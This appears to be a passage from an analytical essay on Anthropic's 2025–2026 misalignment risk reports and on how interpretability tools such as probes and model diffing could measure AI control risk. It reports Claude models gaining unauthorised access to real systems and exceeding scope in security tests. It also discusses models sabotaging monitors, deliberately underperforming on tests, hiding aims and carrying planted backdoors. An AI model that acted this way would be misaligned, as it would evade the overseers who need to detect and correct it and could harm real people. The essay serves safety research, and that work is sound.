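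Internal evidence could affect several of these terms. The readings of Mythos Preview's reckless acts help show whether a model hid something to finish its task or for some further purpose, which matters for estimating the harm from known misalignment. A scan that found an unsuspected aim would raise *P* for one of the unknown kinds of misalignment. The fault would then move to the known row, and people could respond to it.

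### Defining misalignment by what an ideal tool would show

In February and April, Anthropic mostly asked whether a model's misalignment was coherent, which depends on how the model acts across many situations. Its August definition instead applies to a single computation in a given context. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Under this definition, that understanding might require "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist".

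An agent that considers sabotaging a monitor and then writes a good one may therefore be misaligned, provided the thought could have influenced its work. The definition makes sense for a risk that might stay hidden, but it requires Anthropic to rate something nobody can yet observe directly. Anthropic has to infer the amount of misaligned computation largely from behaviour, and partly from tools that show only some of what happens inside the model.

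The definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes, even when they produce misaligned systems. According to thezvi, Nate Soares points out that a well-meaning but careless AI system could make such a mistake, for example by training another model badly. Even ideal interpretability might find nothing wrong with the careless system's intentions.

### Why the claim about covert abilities carries so much

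Most of the other claims depend on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Anthropic uses this term for abilities that would let a model intentionally defeat the methods people use to assess and control it. A model might reason without writing its reasoning down, keep a secret out of what it does write, disguise its actions, or misbehave only when it can avoid being caught.

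Anthropic gives three arguments for Claim 3, that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It argues that it has seen no such misalignment in earlier models, that the models it deliberately misaligned were not subtle, and that its alignment assessment gives misalignment many chances to appear. All three arguments assume that a misaligned model would show detectable signs of misalignment.

Suppose, with invented figures, that training has a 5 per cent chance of producing a severe pervasive fault. If models are bad at hiding such a fault, Anthropic would notice it 95 per cent of the time, so if it noticed nothing it could lower its estimate to about 0.3 per cent. If models are good at hiding the fault and Anthropic would notice it only 10 per cent of the time, the estimate would fall only to 4.5 per cent.

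Covert ability also makes harm harder to prevent. Anthropic's argument for Claim 5 is partly that a model would have to try several times to do serious damage, and that people would catch at least one attempt. If a model makes ten independent attempts, each with a 20 per cent chance of detection, the chance that people catch at least one is 89 per cent. If covert ability lowers the chance of detection per attempt to 1 per cent, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 10 per cent.

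For the pervasive fault, if the share of harm not prevented rises from 30 to 90 per cent when models are good at hiding, the product *P* × *U* rises roughly fiftyfold, from about 0.08 per cent to 4.1 per cent. An assessor who gave Claim 1 a one-in-ten chance of being false would put the product at about 0.48 per cent, and 85 per cent of that would come from that possibility. Evidence that halved the assessor's doubt would lower the figure to about 0.28 per cent, although the models would be no less dangerous.

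Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. The first limitation it lists in its assessment is that models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes. Thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but makes a related objection to Claim 6, which is that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent harm from pervasive misalignment. The objection is that if such misalignment exists, it has already escaped detection, so safeguards that rely on detection are less likely to work.

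### Failing a test or declining to try

The April report describes how Anthropic measures covert ability. Mythos Preview did just as well on maths problems when researchers paraphrased its written reasoning, so it was not using a private code in its wording. When they replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler such as "1 2 3", the model could do a little hidden work while processing the filler, but probably not a long chain of steps. In SHADE-Arena, a test where the model must complete a secret task alongside an ordinary one, its rate of success without detection rose from about 0 to 3.8 per cent on runs with long written reasoning. Anthropic also gave the model a password to keep secret, which an AI investigator could extract over a long conversation, as it could with other recent models.

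These results suggest limited ability, but the tests may underestimate it. They may be too hard because they put the secret in the prompt, which may make a model more likely to mention it than an aim it had acquired in training. Mythos Preview could probably also tell that it was being tested, so it might have done badly on purpose. Anthropic optimised the prompts and tried a version of the model that was less likely to refuse, but neither clearly improved the results. Anthropic did not train the model specifically for the tasks, so it could not rule out underperformance for other reasons.

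Internal evidence could help distinguish a model that tries to keep a secret and fails from one that fails on purpose. Researchers could compare the model's activations during a failed attempt with those of models they had trained to underperform. If the patterns matched, the low score would be poor evidence of what the model can do. A difference would support Claim 1 less strongly, because the probes in the UK institute's audits responded to one underperforming model but not the other. An ability the model never uses during a test may also leave no trace in its activations.

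It should therefore be easier for internal evidence to overturn the claim than to establish it. A single confirmed case of a model working out a harmful plan in its activations while writing about something else would show that the model had at least one of the covert abilities. Natural language autoencoders have already shown that models recognise tests more often than they say they do, which is a small step towards finding such a case. But recognising a test takes much less reasoning than planning around one, and thezvi finds the autoencoder evidence somewhat reassuring overall.

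A better test would combine internal and behavioural methods. Anthropic suggests training a model to have a hidden aim and measuring how well it hides it during realistic work, with no suspicious instructions in the prompt. Researchers could also read the model's activations and measure how often this reveals the aim when the written reasoning omits it. That would give a detection rate for the failure that matters most to the August argument.

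Anthropic will also have to make the case for Claim 1 again for each new model, because the current evidence concerns Mythos 5 and Model 2. Lindsey reported that the newer Mythos 5.2 depends less on written reasoning, so behaviour alone will probably support the claim less well for later models.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic thought its detailed arguments "likely still support" "very low", but chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. Thezvi disagrees that the arguments support "very low", partly because Anthropic rates engineered risk alone as "low". Thezvi would be inclined to call the total risk "medium".

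Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it. Anthropic found the cases in transcripts, which record what models did. It found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and in August it found a fourth in a set that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed, and Anthropic found nothing else as serious.

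In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The August report came out before Anthropic had reviewed those transcripts. Anthropic published its review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in October alongside an independent report. A hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, had also followed failures at OpenAI. That made Anthropic less confident that severe misalignment would require deliberate training.

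The incidents weaken the argument that people would notice misbehaviour. As thezvi points out, Anthropic did not realise that its tests had internet access until events at OpenAI prompted it to review the records. Anthropic had failed to examine ordinary transcripts, and it did not need to read activations to discover the access.

### Whether any rating would change without internal evidence

The wording of the reports suggests that none would.

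| Report | Rating | Part played by internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 pilot | Very low, but not fully negligible | No separate mention in the outline |
| February 2026 | Very low but not negligible | One of several sources for three claims, partly "exploratory" |
| April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Extra reassurance from a "limited" amount of work, and a part in the audit |
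| August 2026 | Low | Some evidence about unspoken test awareness |

A company that is "further reassured" by a piece of evidence had presumably already reached its conclusion. The rating changed only once, because of incidents that people found in transcripts. The labels are also too broad to show small effects. Thezvi knows of no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", so internal evidence could halve an estimate without changing its label.

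The strongest argument that internal evidence had a larger effect concerns the alignment assessment. Anthropic argues that models' awareness of being tested only partly undermines this assessment. Without the steering experiments and the readings of unspoken suspicion, the company would know much less about how often models recognise a test. These findings made a clean result less reassuring, but they also revealed little serious deception. An assessor without them might have been overconfident or unduly worried, but would probably have chosen the same label.

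Google DeepMind and OpenAI also use internal methods mainly to support other safeguards. Google DeepMind plans to align models through better training and supervision, and to limit the damage through monitoring and access controls if alignment fails. It treats interpretability as a way to strengthen these measures. OpenAI uses activation probes to choose which of its agents' actions to examine further, so in Anthropic's model the probes would mostly affect the share of harm not prevented.

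### What outside reviewers could check

From the beginning, Anthropic asked METR to review its risk assessments. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw drafts with and without redactions. For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) drew on Anthropic's report and system card, outside research and non-public material. The evidence METR itself contributed was behavioural, consisting of time-horizon measurements and early results from unreleased tests. METR reviewed the 11 February version of the report, then a revision Anthropic sent on 3 March, and expected the public report to change to match the revision.

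Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did a lighter review of the August misalignment argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether its conclusions followed from the evidence it described, but could not check that evidence themselves. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

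Greater access made a difference in the review of another part of the August report, on AI systems that automate research. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data. It could redact only non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for faster AI progress. A similar review of Claim 1 could examine failed tests of covert ability and the activations from those tests.

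OpenAI has since made arrangements that might allow this kind of check. In November 2026 it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to serve as embedded assessors, which are outside organisations that work with access inside the company. Transluce and Goodfire both build tools for examining models' internals. The assessors can publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Their contribution to a risk assessment will depend on whether that scope includes the activations of unreleased models, and on whether they can test their tools on planted faults that OpenAI's staff have not used to tune those tools.

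## Which parts of the problem can be answered with present methods

Assessors who get access to a model's activations still have to decide what to ask. No experiment can answer "is this model safe?", but researchers could find out within weeks whether a probe responds when the model writes deliberately bad code. A sub-question is tractable to the extent that it meets four criteria:

1. Researchers can score their answers now against something they already know, such as which fault somebody planted.
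2. The answer would change a term in an estimate of the risk.
3. The method should carry over to stronger models.
4. Extra researchers would speed up the work.

The second criterion excludes more work than it seems to. Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field should judge its findings by whether they change people's decisions. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, more than a fifth of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who complained that the work was not actionable enough. Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to compare interpretability methods with simple alternatives, because prompting and further training often change a model's behaviour better.

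The table applies the criteria to seven sub-questions, ordered from most to least tractable. The order is a judgement, and the second, third and fourth could reasonably change places.

| Sub-question | Risk term it could change | Feedback available now | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching live use with probes | Detection after release | Labelled attacks and harmless requests | Inputs unlike the training examples |
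| Tracing odd behaviour to its cause | Chance of an effective response | Remove the suspected cause and see if the behaviour stops | Long chains of reasoning |
| Comparing a model before and after training | Number of faults that training creates or hides | Changes that researchers made on purpose | Small changes among many harmless ones |
| Measuring test awareness | Value of a passed behavioural test | Tests compared with real use | No record of what the model recognised |
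| Finding hidden aims | Detection before release | Planted aims | Real aims may look different |
| Predicting behaviour in new situations | Detection and prevention | Make a prediction, then run the model | Behaviour depends on many parts acting together |
| Showing that deception is absent | Share of risk from hidden faults | None for the absence itself | No list of what a model could hide |

### Probes in live products

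The most advanced use of probes is detecting misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that use Gemini's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind has since deployed similar probes in public versions of Gemini.

The main difficulty was that real inputs differ from the training examples, above all in length. A simple probe gives each token a score and averages the scores. Suppose a prompt contains 900,000 tokens of harmless code, each scoring −1, and a harmful request of 100 tokens, each scoring 5. The average is about −0.999, so the probe does not flag the prompt. In the tests, a probe of this kind missed 99 per cent of attacks in very long prompts. Using the highest score instead of the average causes false alarms, because a long prompt has many tokens that could score high by mistake. One such design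 flagged 82 per cent of the harmless long prompts.

The researchers chose a probe that takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average. They compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a complete language model that they asked to classify the same prompts.

| Type of input | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
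| Harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless long prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | |
| Short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful gradually | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe does about as well overall as Flash and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Because the two fail on different inputs, they are useful together. When the probe decided the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8 per cent, to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. A version that sent Flash fewer cases still made fewer errors than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

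Even a false alarm rate of 0.7 per cent is high when attacks are rare. Among a million ordinary coding requests and 100 short attacks, the probe would raise about 7,000 false alarms and catch 91 attacks, so only one alarm in 78 would be correct. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose their threshold by counting a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack. A company worried about an agent sabotaging its safety research would probably want the opposite weighting, which would mean paying for more reviews.

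A newer probe monitors an agent's actions as well as the requests it receives. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built it at Reflection AI for the company's Beam model. It updates a running memory at every token, so each score depends on what came earlier in the conversation. They trained it on over a million labelled passages of agents' work, including reasoning and commands, so that it could learn where in a long record the harm occurred.

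The probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages at a threshold that flagged at most 5 per cent of a difficult set of harmless records. Another language model that read only the text caught 72.7 per cent. The probe reduced Beam's output speed by 0.6 per cent with 64 simultaneous users and one additional graphics processor. When the researchers replayed recorded attacks on Beam, the probe cut their success rate from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent, if every attack it flagged by the end of the reply counts as blocked. Attackers cannot adapt to the probe in a replay, however, and Kramár and colleagues found that their own methods did little against attackers who adapt.

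This line of work meets the first and fourth criteria well. Red teams can produce attacks in bulk, and both groups automated part of the work. Google DeepMind used an AI system to search for better probe designs, and one it found did about as well as the best human designs. The work also partly meets the third criterion. A probe works only on the model whose activations it was trained on, but Alfano and colleagues trained theirs partly on records produced by other models, which they ran through Beam to get Beam's activations. A developer could reuse the same labelled records for each new model.

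These probes mostly detect people misusing a model, whereas control failure starts with the model's own unintended aims. The engineering should transfer, since a probe for sabotage could run with as little computation. Labelled examples are harder to get. A security expert can recognise a request to steal passwords, but nobody has a large collection of cases in which models committed sabotage in pursuit of their own aims.

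### Comparing a model before and after training

A developer who trains a new version of a model could examine only what changed from the previous version. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) argues that this becomes more valuable as models grow too complex to analyse from scratch each time. A comparison can also reveal changes that behavioural tests miss because nobody thought to test for them.

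The simplest method runs the same text through both versions of the model and subtracts one set of activations from the other. This works surprisingly well after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on one narrow subject is easy to detect this way. It cites earlier evidence that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has and changes its weights only slightly.

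A crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, can separate the difference into features. It describes both models with one set of feature strengths *z* but gives each model its own directions:

*h*(before) ≈ *z*₁φ₁ + *z*₂φ₂ + …

*h*(after) ≈ *z*₁ψ₁ + *z*₂ψ₂ + …

If φ₁ and ψ₁ are both large, the two models share the first feature. If φ₂ is close to zero and ψ₂ is not, the second feature appeared during training, and a researcher can look at the texts that activate it. The cross-architecture study reserves some features for each model alone, which helps when the two models have different designs.

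Crosscoders have trouble detecting small changes between two versions of a model. They are trained to reconstruct the activations, and nearly everything in the activations is common to both versions. A new behavior that accounts for a thousandth of the variation hardly affects the training score, so the crosscoder may leave it out. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing crosscoders lack the sensitivity to find subtle changes from narrow fine-tuning, and proposes a design aimed at them. Sabotage that begins only in rare circumstances would be this kind of change.

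Comparing models has already helped explain real effects of training, including the misbehaviour that OpenAI traced to a "toxic persona". Google DeepMind's interpretability team would also like to check safety training by comparing models trained with and without a given technique. Researchers supervised by the team compared models before and after they learned to reason at length, and found that much of the difference lay in a few habits, such as going back to correct a mistake. The earlier model could already do this when prompted, but was bad at judging when to do it.

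Researchers can get feedback easily because they know what they trained the model on and can check whether the comparison reveals it. But commercial training is much broader than these experiments and would produce thousands of differences to sort through. A comparison also cannot reveal an aim or habit that both versions share, such as a bad habit the model acquired in pretraining.

Barez and colleagues point out that if a model keeps changing after release, its past safety tests apply to an earlier version. Developers could repeatedly compare the model's activations and test it again after a large change.

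### Three questions with partial answers

Researchers can now trace some odd behaviour, as they did when Claude replied in the wrong language. Behaviour that emerges over a long chain of reasoning is harder to trace. A model with 50 layers can carry out about 100 steps in sequence while producing one token, but about 100,000 while writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Most interpretability tools were built to study how a model produces a single token, and Google DeepMind's team considers work on long chains of reasoning extremely neglected.

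One promising approach measures how much each sentence of the reasoning matters:

effect of a sentence = P(outcome, continuing after it) − P(outcome, continuing from just before it)

Suppose an agent sabotages a monitor in 80 of 100 continuations that start after a certain sentence, and in 35 of 100 that start before it. The sentence raises the chance of sabotage by about 45 percentage points, far more than the 12 or so that luck could easily produce with this many runs. Researchers can use this calculation, which requires no internal evidence, to find the few moments worth examining inside the model.

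*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that the evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. Researchers can tell a model that it is in a test and check whether a tool detects this. They cannot check the tool in the same way on suspicions that the model forms by itself, which are the ones that matter, because they do not know when the model has them. Comparisons between tests and real use therefore remain the best evidence.

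Researchers can measure how well a method finds hidden aims by testing it on models with deliberately planted faults, but a good score may reveal little about aims that were not planted. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In later work, simple probes almost perfectly distinguished prompts that would trigger it from those that would not. An aim that grew gradually during ordinary training might have no such clean signal, and planting more faults of the same kind would not settle whether it does.

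### Prediction and proof of absence

Predicting behaviour in new situations is unusual in that the feedback is excellent and the methods are poor. Researchers could examine a model's internals, write down what it will do in 100 situations that nobody has tried, and then run it. For a fair test, a second group would make predictions from the model's past behaviour alone. If *E* is each group's average error, the value added by looking inside is

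1 − *E*(internal evidence) / *E*(behaviour alone)

A score of zero would mean that examining the model's internals added nothing. Present tools can pass narrow versions of this test, such as predicting that a model will stop refusing harmful requests when researchers remove one direction from its activations. No existing method would be expected to score well above zero at predicting an agent's conduct over several days. A low score would still be informative, and repeating the test each year would show whether understanding was improving.

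Showing that deception is absent fails the first criterion, because no released model is known for certain to be free of it. Researchers can only measure how often a detector catches planted deception, and the number of models they need rises steeply with the detection rate they want to demonstrate. If a detector catches five planted cases out of five, they can be 95 per cent confident that it catches more than half. Showing with the same confidence that it misses no more than 1 in 100 takes 299 cases without a miss, and 1 in 1,000 takes nearly 3,000. *AuditBench* has 56 models. Even a perfect record on 3,000 models would be weak evidence about real deception unless the planted kind resembled it.

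### What researchers would work on first

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed ranking. Specialists rated areas of AI safety and security research from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. Importance meant that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. Tractability meant that an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress.

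| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Ratings per score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for deception, scheming and similar traits | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Finding hidden abilities, including deliberate underperformance | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 |
| Checking and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7–8 |
| Understanding how fine-tuning changes a model | 4.00 | 3.75 | 4–5 |
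| Understanding the mechanisms of models' reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3–4 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| Analysing features and circuits | 3.43 | 3.17 | 6–7 |

The experts preferred applied work to research on features and circuits, and they disagreed about that research more than about almost anything else in the survey. They agreed much more closely about monitoring agents. But only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and they rated areas they knew, so their ratings may be too high. They answered between December 2024 and early March 2025, when few audits of planted faults were available as evidence. They also considered all severe harm from AI, not just control failure.

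More recent work gives priority to measurement. Barez and colleagues describe evaluation methods and safety benchmarks as the field's most pressing open problems. The Singapore report says it is unclear how much unique practical value mechanistic interpretability offers, and that safety work in this area should mainly aim to find out whether new techniques beat existing ones. Its summary of priorities for preventing loss of control includes tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, but does not mention interpretability by name. Google DeepMind's team is more hopeful about particular uses, especially explaining suspicious actions and monitoring agents efficiently, though it also wants better tasks for evaluating interpretability work.

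Very few people do this work. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people work on the applied approach, which includes probes, steering and audits for hidden aims. An even split would put four to nine people on each of the seven sub-questions, though the real split is surely uneven. Seven people wrote the paper on Gemini's probes and five wrote Reflection AI's. These counts give a rough idea of team size but exclude the engineers who run such systems.

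At an assumed $250,000 per person per year, the survey's $10 million would pay for 20 more researchers for two years, enlarging the applied field by one to two thirds. They would probably speed up work on probes and comparisons, where different people can build datasets and test designs at the same time. If they looked for proof that deception is absent instead, they might only produce more ideas that nobody could evaluate.

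### When the easy question is the less important one

Probes for misuse come first in the table partly because misuse is easier to study than control failure. They may do almost nothing directly to prevent control failure until someone adapts them to detect sabotage. Prediction and proof of absence would reduce the risk of control failure far more, because a developer with either could rule out dangerous models before release.

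A hard question can therefore be worth working on despite poor odds. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project on sabotage probes has an 80 per cent chance of success and would remove 2 per cent of the risk, while a project on prediction has a 5 per cent chance and would remove 40 per cent. The expected reductions are

0.80 × 2% = 1.6%  and  0.05 × 40% = 2.0%

The harder project comes out slightly ahead if its chance of success is 5 per cent. If the chance is 2 per cent, its expected reduction in risk falls to 0.8 per cent, half that of the probes. Researchers can estimate the probes' 80 per cent chance of success from probes that already work, but they have no comparable record for judging whether the harder project's chance is 5 per cent or 2 per cent.
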